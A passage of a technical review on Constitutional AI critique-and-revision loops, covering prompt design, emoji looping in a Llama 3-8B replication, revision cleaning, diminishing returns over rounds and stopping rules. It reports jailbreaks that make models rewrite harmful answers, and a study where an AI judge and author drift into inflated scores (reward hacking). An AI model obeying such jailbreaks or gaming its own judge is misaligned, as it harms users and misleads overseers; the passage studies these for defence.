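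NVIDIA's settings also include a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Some penalty is reasonable because the tutorial has the model always choose the most likely next word, which is known to encourage loops. But if the penalty also counts words in the prompt, it could work against the lesson of the unchanged answers by making it harder for the model to copy a sound answer exactly.

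A direct instruction may be enough for more recent models. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs* (2025), the prompts had no demonstrations, and the revision request ended with "Output only the revised response." To separate the roles, the researchers gave most of the models two system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), one casting the model as "an ethical evaluator" for critiques and the other as a helpful assistant for answers and revisions. They report missed harms and incomplete rewrites, but not confused roles. They also found, without giving figures, that the words "if necessary" in the critique request kept the models from flagging and altering harmless answers, as Anthropic's unchanged examples do.

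The role instruction caused problems in one model, Gemma-2, which has no separate place for a system prompt. When the researchers put the instruction at the start of the user's message instead, both the original and the revised answers became more harmful, so they dropped it.

LangChain has also moved away from demonstrations. Its newer sample prompts, which have a yes-or-no field for the verdict, contain only instructions. Separate fields solve the formatting problem, but they don't show the model what a good critique looks like, and a small model may still need to see examples.

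### Repeated emojis in the Llama 3-8B replication

Leftover phrases are easy to spot and delete. In the 2025 replication with Llama 3-8B, Zhang ran into a worse problem, a fault in the revisions that changed how the trained model wrote.

Zhang first tuned the model to follow instructions. The model then revised its own answers, which produced about 11,000 examples, 10,000 of them for training. The second stage used 5,000 of the pairs that GPT-4o had ranked.

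The final model was safer but less helpful, with an attack success rate of 42% and an MT-Bench score of 5.46. At the end of some answers, it also wrote a polite closing sentence, wished the user a great day with a smiley, and then kept repeating variations of both. Zhang traced this to the training data, where many final revisions contained repeated emojis. On this account, the model learned to repeat and did the same with whole sentences.

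This is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by training a second model without the emojis. Zhang also attributes the loss of helpfulness to the model refusing toxic questions, an odd explanation because MT-Bench consists of ordinary helpfulness questions. The looping endings may account for more of the loss, but Zhang doesn't report how many MT-Bench answers had them.

The study can't show whether better prompts would have prevented the emojis, because Zhang compared the final model only with the instruction-tuned Llama it started from and didn't vary the critique requests, the revision requests or the use of demonstrations. The method description doesn't mention demonstrations.

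One published sample suggests that demonstrations might have helped. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it, and the model starts a list of historical robbers. The critique finds no offensive content in the answer and objects only to the admiring tone of the question. The model then drops the history and writes about the severity of crime instead. Anthropic's demonstrations about the boss and about welfare cover nearly the same situation, and both leave the answer unchanged.

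Zhang argues that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem because of its size. Size may matter, but Hugging Face reported no such collapse with Mistral 7B, which is slightly smaller than Llama 3-8B. Any of several other differences in Hugging Face's recipe could have protected the model. Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the revisions with demonstrations in the prompt, and Hugging Face added a large set of helpful conversations to the fine-tuning data, while Zhang's supervised stage used only the revised answers.

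### Cleaning the revisions

In the first study, Zhang only recommended having a stronger model clean up the output. Zhang then made this clean-up the subject of a later Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. The project used GPT-4o-mini to reduce repeated sentences to one, remove piled-up sign-offs, strip emojis and stray foreign characters, delete sentences cut off in the middle, and then repair the punctuation.

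The cleaning prompt also forbids GPT-4o-mini to answer or continue the conversation, add content, or make an answer more or less willing to help. It must return an already clean answer unchanged. The ban on answering guards against another kind of role confusion, since a chat model that receives a harmful question and a reply might respond to the question instead of tidying the reply. The ban on changing the stance protects the labels, because if the cleaner softened a refusal, the developer would no longer know what behavior the data would train.

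Zhang cleaned the text once after revision, before the supervised stage, and again after that stage, when the tuned model wrote pairs of new answers for GPT-4o to compare. The second cleaning was needed because an 8-billion-parameter model can still repeat itself after training on clean data.

Zhang then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and tracked the implicit reward of each answer, which is

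$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ was 0.1. A positive reward means training has made the answer more likely. The margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward.

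| Training step | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.625 |
| 30 | 0.423 | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.658 |
| 39 | 0.469 | 0.093 | 0.377 | 0.676 |

The final margin means that training multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 43 for a typical pair. The starting accuracy of 0.316 is below chance, but this is probably an artefact. The two models are identical before the first update, so every reward is zero and no chosen answer can score higher than the rejected one.

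Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, fell only slightly, from 1.199 to 1.136. In the supervised stage, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, had fallen smoothly from about 2.06 to about 1.73. Zhang concludes from these results that neither stage collapsed.

The figures support only the conclusion that the training ran smoothly and the model learned to favour the chosen answers. DPO calculates its rewards on answers prepared in advance, whereas looping appears when a model writes freely. A falling loss isn't reassuring either, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a model would learn it quickly. Zhang notes that the new curves match the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which produced the looping model.

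Tests of the finished model would settle the question, but Zhang prepared them without running them. The project therefore has no attack success rate, MT-Bench score or repetition score for the cleaned models, and the 42% and 5.46 figures are for the original pipeline. Zhang calls these tests the main remaining step.

The planned repetition scores would be useful to any developer, because they need no judge model. One of them, for sequences of $n$ words, is

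$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

The text "have a great day have a great day" contains seven two-word sequences, of which four are different, so its rep-2 is $1 - 4/7$, or about 0.43. Another score, the tail-loop rate, is the share of answers whose last sentence or last four words appear earlier in the same answer. A developer could calculate both on the revisions and send only the suspicious ones to a stronger model. Zhang had planned to compare simple rules, cleaning by a language model, a mixture of the two and no cleaning, but ran only the GPT-4o-mini version.

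Because Zhang cleaned both answers in each pair, the pairs also contain no examples of a looping answer being rejected for a clean one. Leaving the loops in the rejected answers might teach the model to avoid them, but this would need a separate rule to keep looping answers from being chosen, because GPT-4o judged only harmlessness.

A pipeline that runs several rounds should probably clean the output after each one. Otherwise, an emoji or announcement left over from the first revision would become part of the draft for the second. Cleaning won't fix a revision that still contains harmful advice under a polite warning, because the cleaner isn't allowed to change how far an answer complies with the request. Developers need a separate check for that.

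## What each added round of revision gains

Each round adds a critique, a revision and probably a clean-up, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the answers. Most studies find a large gain in the first round. They differ about the gains from the second, third and fourth, partly because they measure different things.

### The 2022 curves

Bai and colleagues took helpful-only models' answers to red-team prompts, revised each one four times, and scored every version with three 52-billion-parameter preference models. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on human comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with each revision, while the helpfulness score fell. They took the rise in harmlessness as a sign that further revisions are worth making.

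The researchers saw less benefit from later revisions when they read samples themselves. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes improved an answer further, but those improvements were harder to see.

Both findings can be true. A preference-model score has no natural ceiling, so a harmless answer can still gain points from a firmer warning or a kinder tone. The model made changes of that kind in the later rounds of the grocery-theft conversation. The curves also show averages, which could rise because the third revision slightly changed the tone of every answer or because it made safe a few answers that were still dangerous after two. The second kind of improvement would matter much more, but detecting it would require a count of the harmful answers left after each round. Bai and colleagues had a model that rated harm on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, but they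 report its scores for trained models, not for successive revisions.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that these results should be taken "with a grain of salt", because preference-model scores are less reliable at high values, which is where the later revisions score. Some of the rise in scores may also come from covering more principles through random draws, rather than from repeated revision itself.

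The most direct way to test what each revision adds would be to train models on different numbers of revisions and compare them. Bai and colleagues trained such a series, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, in which SL-CAI-$n$ learned from every revision up to and including the $n$-th. However, they don't report a separate score for any of the four. Their crowdworker comparisons show a single SL-CAI model at each size, presumably the one trained on all four revisions.

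The definition of SL-CAI-$n$ helps resolve the paper's inconsistency about its training data. It agrees with the method section, because a model trained "up to and including" the fourth revision has all four in its training data.

Scores for the four models would still have been hard to interpret, because each added revision raises the share of harmlessness examples in the training set. If the helpfulness answers stayed the same, that share grew from about 40% for SL-CAI-1 to 73% for SL-CAI-4. SL-CAI-4 could therefore be more harmless because of the larger share, not because the later revisions are better. Anyone repeating the experiment could avoid this by training each model on the $n$-th revision alone, which keeps the mixture constant.

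### Rewriting only the answers that fail

Later studies count failures instead of averaging scores, and several stop rewriting an answer once it passes a check. In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested critique and revision as a defence against jailbreaks on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Meta had trained Llama-2-7b-chat for safety, while the developers of Zephyr-7b-beta and Starling-LM-7b-alpha had focused on helpfulness. Each model produced 2,623 answers to 619 jailbreak prompts. A separate "cost model", trained to rate harm, scored the answers, and only those it rated harmful went through another round, up to ten rounds in total.

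The critique began with the fixed words "The problem with this response is that" because the less safe models tended to approve of any answer that did what the user asked. This wording assumes the response has a fault, but here the cost model had already found one.

In Kim and colleagues' results, the first round of revision produced nearly all of the drop in attack success rate, although they describe the gains as levelling off after the fourth round. The first round cut Llama-2's rate from 11.9% to zero, Starling's from 74.1% to 2.0%, and Zephyr's from 79.7% to 5.3%. Starling and Zephyr never reached zero.

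More rounds helped so little because each one left the jailbreak in the prompt. In the remaining failures, the critique was usually right, but the revision step went wrong. When the jailbreak told the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", the model sometimes obeyed and wrote the harmful answer again.

Kim and colleagues then put the user's message and the draft into JSON so that the model would treat the jailbreak as text to work on and not as an instruction. One round in this format brought Zephyr down to 1.8%, which took five rounds with the ordinary prompt. For Starling, one JSON round matched three ordinary ones. Fixing the cause of the failures was a better use of computation than repeating the ordinary prompt.

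*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system of this kind. An "assessor" model checks each answer against written policies and identifies those the answer most probably breaks. A "rewriter" model then revises the answer with those policies in its prompt. The assessor checks the revision, and if it still finds a problem, the rewriter receives an updated list of policies. Each round therefore addresses the problem that remains, whereas a randomly drawn principle may be irrelevant.

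The assessor accepted 99.1% of the flagged answers after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three. The system replaced the rest with a standard refusal. Bei and colleagues report similar results on three benchmarks that they had not used to train the rewriter.

The main weakness of these figures is that Bei and colleagues also used the assessor to train the rewriter. They generated candidate rewrites, kept those the assessor scored as safest, and tuned the rewriter to produce more like them. A high acceptance rate from the same assessor therefore partly measures how well that training worked.

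Two outside judges, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, rated the safety of the first rewrite at 3.98 out of 4 on average, which supports the assessor's verdict. But only 76.8% of their ratings counted the rewrite as good overall, meaning that it scored at least 3 for safety, for keeping legitimate information and, where the request had a legitimate part, for helpfulness. Given the safety average, at most about 1% of the safety ratings could have been below 3, so nearly all the shortfall must come from lost information or unhelpfulness. Extra rounds would not repair those rewrites, because the assessor checks only for safety and has already passed them.

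*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where failures are much less obvious. Its system gives emotional support, and a judge model checks each reply against a scoring guide for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that avoids pressure and draws out people's own reasons for change. The judge either allows the reply or requests a revision and explains what to improve. The researchers tested the system on conversations with a simulated person seeking help, not with patients.

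In the multi-round test, a conversation passed if its scores were no more than two standard deviations below the average for good human counselling. The share that passed rose from 69.0% before any revision to 87.8% after four rounds. For this study and the other two, the table shows the share of cases that still failed each study's own test.

| Test | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
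|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling, jailbreaks | 74.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Zephyr, jailbreaks | 79.7% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| PolicyMem, flagged answers | 100% | 0.9% | not given | at most 0.1% | – | – |
| PAIR-SAFE, conversations | 31.0% | 22.8% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 12.2% | – |

Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues report pass rates that rose 18.8 points over four rounds of revision, with 8.2 points (44%) coming from the first round and 6.7 from the second. These results don't support their conclusion that one revision captures most of the possible improvement. The percentages fit a set of 255 conversations, in which case the four rounds added 21, 17, 7 and 3 passes.

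Their other evidence for stopping early is stronger. Most of the counselling scores improved significantly with the first revision, and none did in later rounds. However, few conversations were still failing by the third and fourth rounds, so a real gain there could have been missed. The researchers also read the revisions and found that the first usually corrected clear faults, such as too many questions or too much direction, while later ones tended to add generic phrases. These phrases might satisfy the judge without improving the conversation, which would explain why the pass rate kept rising when the scores did not improve significantly.

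### Repeating one instruction for every answer

Two studies by another group gave models the same general instruction for many rounds, with no critique and no check to stop revising answers that were already good. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, ran three tests on Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. Two were multiple choice. BBQ asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the right one is "unknown", and Winogender asks for a pronoun that doesn't assume someone's gender from their job. In the third, RealToxicity, the model wrote text that might turn toxic.

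On both multiple-choice tests, the model did best in the first of five rounds. On the writing test, toxicity continued to fall over several of the ten rounds. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. A written passage can improve gradually, while a multiple-choice answer has only a few possible values.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside the model by measuring how closely its activations matched a toxic or biased direction. On the multiple-choice tests, the final-layer readings were almost the same across rounds. On the writing test, the readings in later layers continued to shift with further rounds, but only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best toxicity reading was about 0.98 and the worst about 1.03. They argue from this that revision instructions help a model find more acceptable words without removing much of the harmful material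 it draws on.

Liu, Mao and colleagues extended the work to six tasks in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), using a version of Zephyr-7B for text and GPT-4 for two tasks with images. Performance settled within about six rounds on average. Multiple-choice tasks usually settled after the first round, and written ones took longer. The jailbreak test also settled in the first round, but the model had to identify harmful answers, which is much easier than rewriting them.

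These studies count rounds differently from harmlessness rewriting. In the 2025 study, the first round adds the instruction to the original question, before the model has written anything to revise. The earlier study appears to count the same way. "One round is enough" therefore means that a moral instruction in the question was enough and asking the model to revise its answer added nothing. Six rounds of writing are one guided answer and five revisions. Harmlessness rewriting starts from an unguided answer, so its first revision probably gains much of what the instruction achieved in these studies.

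The researchers think the plateau occurs because the repeated instruction activates a moral "concept" inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain and its answers less varied. To test the link, they used pairs of rounds from 2,000 text prompts to train a simple classifier to predict, from the change in the concept, whether uncertainty had fallen. It was right 83% of the time. This shows that the two change together, but not that one causes the other. A stable answer also isn't necessarily a good one, since a model can settle on a flawed answer.

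Another of their experiments suggests that the plateau might not carry over to Constitutional AI. When they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal state immediately became more toxic, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. The model's state seems to depend more on the current instruction than on progress from earlier rounds. Bai and colleagues drew a new principle every round, so their model may have had less chance to settle. The final revision of the theft answer is consistent with this, since it removed the statement that theft is illegal in order to suit imaginary children.

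### Why the curves level off at different points

Much of the difference between the studies comes from what happens to an answer that is already good. Let $h_k$ be the share of harmful answers after round $k$. Suppose that a rewrite fixes a harmful answer with probability $f$ and spoils a harmless one with probability $b$. If the model rewrites every answer in every round, then

$$h_{k+1} = (1-f)\,h_k + b\,(1-h_k),$$

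and the share settles at $b/(f+b)$. With $f = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, it settles at about 1.1%, however many rounds the developer runs. If the share starts below that level, rewriting raises it. This could be why self-critique made answers to the CoSafe dialogues less safe.

If the model rewrites only the answers that fail, the second term disappears and $h_{k+1} = (1-f)\,h_k$, so the share of answers the judge marks as failures cannot rise. The steady declines in the table follow partly from this design, so they are not evidence that rewriting good answers is safe.

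The simple formula also overestimates how quickly failures disappear. Zephyr fixed 93% of its harmful answers in the first round. At that rate, only about 0.4% of all answers would still have been harmful after the second round, but 2.9% were. The success rate on the remaining answers dropped to 45% in the second round, 28% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Prompts differ in difficulty, and the easy ones are fixed first, so each round starts with a harder set than the one before. Ordinary red-team questions may leave fewer hard cases than jailbreaks do, because they contain no instruction to ignore the revision request.

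A stronger rewriter leaves less for later rounds to fix. In the PolicyMem experiments, an untrained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, produced good first rewrites by the outside judges' standard 37.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the same model after training. A larger untrained model, Qwen3-8B, reached 69.3%. Better prompts have a similar effect, as with the JSON format for jailbreaks and an explicit prohibition for toxic text in one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested. If results keep improving through the fourth round, the first round may therefore have been weak.

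The point at which further revision seems to stop helping depends on the judge. In the main *PAIR-SAFE* experiment, the judge with the counselling guide requested revisions for 32.67% of replies, while a generic judge, which looked for safety, helpfulness and empathy, requested them for 0.39%. A developer relying on the generic judge would have concluded that revision was unnecessary.

A judge's mistakes also matter more as failures become rare. The cost model that Kim, Yuk and Cho used as a judge classified answers correctly about 95.6% of the time on a standard safety benchmark. Starling's final failure rate of 0.4% comes to about 11 answers, and Zephyr's 1.4% to about 37. Some of those could be harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged, while harmful answers that it missed never entered the loop. The researchers also cut every answer off at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so an answer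 that turned harmful after that point could have passed.

Each added round gives the judge another chance to miss a harm. Suppose a judge overlooks 10% of harmful answers and the rewriter cannot fix a particular one. If the judge's mistakes are independent from one draft to the next, that answer has a 34% chance of passing at least once in four rounds. The measured failure rate then falls even though the answer is still harmful. Checking the finished answers with a different judge, as Bei and colleagues did for single rewrites, would catch some of these cases.

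### What one round and four rounds cost

Each round with a critique takes two model calls, and the original answer takes one. The number of calls per training example therefore depends on whether the developer trains on only the last revision or on all of them.

| Method | Revisions used for training | Calls per example, one round | Calls per example, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Last only | 3 | 9 |
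| Critique and revision | All | 3 | 2.25 |
| Direct revision | Last only | 2 | 5 |
| Direct revision | All | 2 | 1.25 |

For the 182,831 red-team prompts in the original data, one round with critiques would have taken 548,493 calls, and four rounds took 1,645,479. If every revision is used for training, four rounds need fewer calls per training example than one round does. But the four examples from one prompt are versions of the same answer, so the model probably learns less from them than from four answers to different prompts.

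Four rounds of revision on one prompt take nine model calls, and the same nine calls could run one round on each of three prompts. Using more prompts is probably better, since a language model can write extra red-team prompts.

Checking answers between rounds and revising only the ones that are still harmful reduces the number of model calls in later rounds. With Zephyr's failure rates and a limit of four rounds, the average answer would go through 0.9 rounds. It would need 2.8 calls to the rewriting model, compared with nine if every answer went through every round, plus 1.9 calls to the judge, including a check of the final version. In the second round, the model would rewrite 53 of every 1,000 answers, using 106 calls instead of 2,000, and about 24 of the 53 would become harmless.

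## When further rewriting makes answers worse

Bai and colleagues published a grocery-theft conversation in which extra rounds of revision made an already sound answer worse. A single 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model wrote all of the text.

| Round | Main point of the critique | Change in the revision | Words | States that theft is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer gives practical advice on committing a crime | Advice against theft and a pointer to food banks replace the tips | 37 | Yes |
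| 2 | No fault; the answer is "perfect" | "Against the law" becomes "illegal", and a phrase about the cost of groceries appears | 42 | Yes |
| 3 | The answer should condemn theft more strongly | Illegality moves to the front, with a remark on harm and a plea not to commit a crime | 54 | Yes |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | The legal point and the direct advice against theft disappear | 51 | No |

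After the first revision, three more rounds added one useful point, that theft harms both other people and the thief. They also removed the direct advice and the mention of the law, and made the answer 14 words longer.

The fourth critique, apparently written under the principle about children, also misdescribed the text. It referred to a "frank discussion of illegality", but the third revision contained only a statement that theft is illegal and a request not to commit a crime.

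A harm classifier would probably rate all four revisions harmless, so a developer who counted only harmful answers would miss this loss. This is a single example, and Bai and colleagues don't count how often a later revision removed something useful.

The helpfulness scores fell with each revision, which suggests that the loss was not limited to this conversation. Part of that drop is intended. Someone who asks for shoplifting tips and gets the address of a food bank has received less of what they asked for, so a helpfulness model will score the answer lower.

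This explains the drop after the first revision better than the later drops, since the first revision usually removed most of the harmful help. The later drops could come from vaguer or more preachy text, or from a minority of answers that still contained harmful help until the second or third revision. The averages can't distinguish between these causes. The rise in the combined score is only weak evidence that the answers improved, because the preference model behind it probably rewarded evasion.

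### Models overrate their own revisions

A model that rewrites a sound answer often can't tell that it has gained nothing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They defined self-bias as the average gap between the score that a model gives its own answer, $\hat{\theta}_i$, and the answer's true quality, $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right).$$

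A positive value means that the model overrates its own output. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-2-7B, on three tasks: translating sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing short texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solving maths problems. Each model drafted an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the earlier text only if the model gave it a higher score.

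Translation scores ran from 0 (perfect) down to −25. For most translations, the researchers estimated true quality with an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. As a check, a graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations per model from before any revision and 50 from after the tenth round. Against the student's marks, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. By the same marks, none of the three models' translations measurably improved.

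One Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still had four rats that had developed diabetes, but "At this point" had become "Presently". The human marker still gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0. A similar change happened in the second round of the theft conversation.

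The revisions did become more fluent and easier to understand with each round, according to an automatic metric. On the concept-writing task, GPT-3.5 included every required concept in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round. After that, coverage levelled off for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' own estimates of it were well above the true figures. Missing words are harder to find when only one or two remain.

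Style seems to explain some of the bias. When the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase translations from another system, quality fell, but the models judged the paraphrases to be improvements. Picking the best of many attempts also made the bias worse. Llama-2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average, and the one it picked as best out of 32 by 20.9. Sampling several revisions of a harmful answer and having the same model choose the safest may cause the same problem.

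Xu and colleagues found that larger model size and outside feedback both reduced self-bias. The bias of the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, stopped growing after about the fifth round, while the bias of the two smaller versions kept rising. Feedback from an outside scoring model helped more. It listed only the place, type and severity of each error, and with it the translations improved from round to round. The human mark for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1.

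None of these tasks involved harmful requests, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The outside scorer also had a correct translation to compare against, and harmlessness rewriting has no equivalent. The finding most likely to carry over is that a model's approval of its own revision is poor evidence that the revision is better. In these experiments, a rule that accepted only improvements didn't stop the bias from growing, because the model that wrote the text also applied the rule.

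### Scores that rise without better answers

Self-bias could come just from using a language model as the judge, whether or not it has taken part in the rewriting. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. Over five rounds, one copy of a model, the judge, gave feedback and scores out of 10, and another copy, the author, edited the essay. Both copies were either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

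The researchers also varied whether the judge and the author each saw one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people graded every essay against the same written criteria, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence. An "offline" judge, the same model with the same instructions, also scored each essay without seeing the exchange.

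With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop roughly agreed with human graders on the original essays but scored the edited ones much higher than they did. Human scores dropped in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the model could score these essays sensibly, and taking part in the loop inflated its scores.

The judge's scores were inflated relative to human scores when the judge and the author, two copies of one model, saw the same history, even if that was a single round. The inflation grew when both saw three rounds. When they saw different amounts, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model make the same mistakes when given the same text, so the author drifts towards essays that the judge scores too highly. Human and model scores both kept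 rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell.

GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores for its later essays rose. Because each combination had 23 essays, the finding about shared history needs replication, and a non-significant gap may still be real.

Essay quality is a matter of taste, so a judge's standards can drift more easily than on a question such as whether an answer explains how to make a weapon. The result therefore probably matters most for later rounds of harmlessness rewriting, where the remaining differences are also about tone and emphasis. The original Constitutional AI procedure is close to the condition that produced the inflation, since one model writes both the critique and the revision with the same text in view. However, it drops the earlier drafts after each round,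 which keeps the shared history short.

A developer can fix this by scoring the finished revision in a new conversation that contains only the user's message and the answer, not the critique or earlier draft. This takes no more compute than scoring it inside the loop.

### Faulty drafts that shape the next attempt

A better judge won't help if the reviser can't stop following the draft. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on eight reasoning tasks covering maths, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved every problem from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them first. The researchers kept only problems that the strongest open models solved on some attempts and failed on others.

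The wrong drafts typically lowered open models' accuracy on competition maths by 10 to 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on ten problems from a 2024 competition. Frontier models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, and from 87.5% to 81.7% on a set from 2025.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach 24, so each solution can be drawn as a tree and compared with another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models didn't copy it outright, but their solutions were closer to it in structure than the ones they wrote from scratch.

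Performance still dropped substantially on most tasks when the models were told that the draft was wrong and not to copy it. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft without being told it was wrong, it still solved only 28.5% of the 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% from scratch, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the first covers only a selected group of cases. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, by contrast, largely recovered once they had rejected the draft.

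GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell gradually when it revised its own previous answer over several rounds, but rose when it made separate attempts and took the most common answer. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to abandon a draft and start again whenever it found an error. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its score on the 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score on the 2025 problems rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

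This kind of drag should matter less for most harmful requests. A refusal with a reason needs far fewer correct steps than a hard maths problem, and the first theft revision kept nothing from its draft. The risk is greater when a good answer has to keep much of the draft, as when a chemistry explanation contains one dangerous step. Drag may also explain why Llama-3.1, in the study of small models, often identified the harm in its answer but then kept the harmful content under a warning.

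If so, revising again is the wrong response to a failed revision. The developer could instead delete the failed text and have the model answer the user's message again with the principle in the prompt. This looks promising because most of the improvement in Liu and colleagues' results came from a moral instruction in the question, but Cheng and colleagues tested fresh starts only on reasoning.

### Counting right answers that turn wrong

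A round of revision can repair some answers and ruin others, and the average score may not show it. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) counted both in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answer 100 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The model then criticised each answer and revised it once.

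| Before the revision | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (59 answers) | 47 | 12 |
| Wrong (41 answers) | 27 | 14 |

The share of right answers rose from 59% to 74%, so the round was worth running. But the model also changed 12 of its 59 right answers to wrong ones, about 20%. The smaller Gemma 3 1B spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

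The repair rate of 27 out of 41 may be too high. In another table, Qi and colleagues report that most successful corrections took three to five steps and only four in 100 took fewer than three. This is hard to reconcile with 27 repairs after a single step, unless the two samples differed in a way the paper doesn't explain.

A puzzle has one right answer, and changing one name from knight to knave makes it wrong. Rewriting a sound refusal is much less likely to make it harmful, because there are many acceptable ways to decline to help a thief. It would be surprising if 20% of sound refusals became harmful, though the CoSafe results for self-critique suggest the rate isn't zero. A developer should also count answers that stay harmless but lose something useful, as the theft answer did in round four.

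### When another round is worth running

These counts turn the earlier formula for repeated rewriting into a simple stopping rule. A round fixes a harmful answer with chance $f$ and spoils a sound one with chance $s$ (the formula's $b$). If a share $h$ of answers is still harmful, another round helps only if

$$hf > (1-h)s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad h > \frac{s}{f+s}.$$

The right-hand side of the second version is the settling level from that formula, so another round is worth running only while the harmful share is above that level.

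Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of answers are still harmful after the first round, and that another round would fix 30% of those but make 2% of the harmless ones harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, the second round would fix $50 \times 0.3 = 15$ and make $950 \times 0.02 = 19$ harmful, so the number of harmful answers would rise from 50 to 54. At these rates, another round would help only if more than 6.25% of answers were still harmful.

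The threshold is much higher in the puzzle results, at about 24%. Gemma 3 4B started well above it, with 41% of its answers wrong, and was only just above it after one round, with 26% wrong. If the rates stayed the same, a second round would repair about 17 answers in 100 and spoil about 15, and a third would gain almost nothing.

The rates change from round to round because early rounds fix the easy cases. If the repair rate fell to 10%, as Zephyr's did by the fourth round of the jailbreak tests, and $s$ stayed at 2%, the harmful share needed to justify another round would be almost 17%. The actual harmful share falls with each round while this threshold rises, so it will usually drop below the threshold early.

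The rule gives repaired and spoiled answers equal weight. That is right if "spoiled" means the answer became harmful, but if it means the answer became vaguer, one repair may be worth several such losses. A developer who values a repair $w$ times as much as avoiding a spoiled answer would run the round when $whf > (1-h)s$. In the invented example, the decision changes once $w$ exceeds only about 1.27.

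To measure $f$ and $s$, the developer labels a sample of answers by hand before and after one round and fills in a four-cell table like the one for the puzzles. The sample needs many sound answers. If the true spoilage rate is 2%, a sample of 100 sound answers will have none spoiled about 13% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the round is safe. With 500 sound answers, the expected number spoiled is 10. Both rates depend on the principle, so a round under the principle about children needs its own measurement.

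### Sending back only the flagged answers

A check between rounds changes the sum, because most sound answers never reach the reviser. Let $d$ be the share of harmful answers that the check flags and $e$ the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. If only flagged answers go back, the round helps when

$$h\,d\,f > (1-h)\,e\,s.$$

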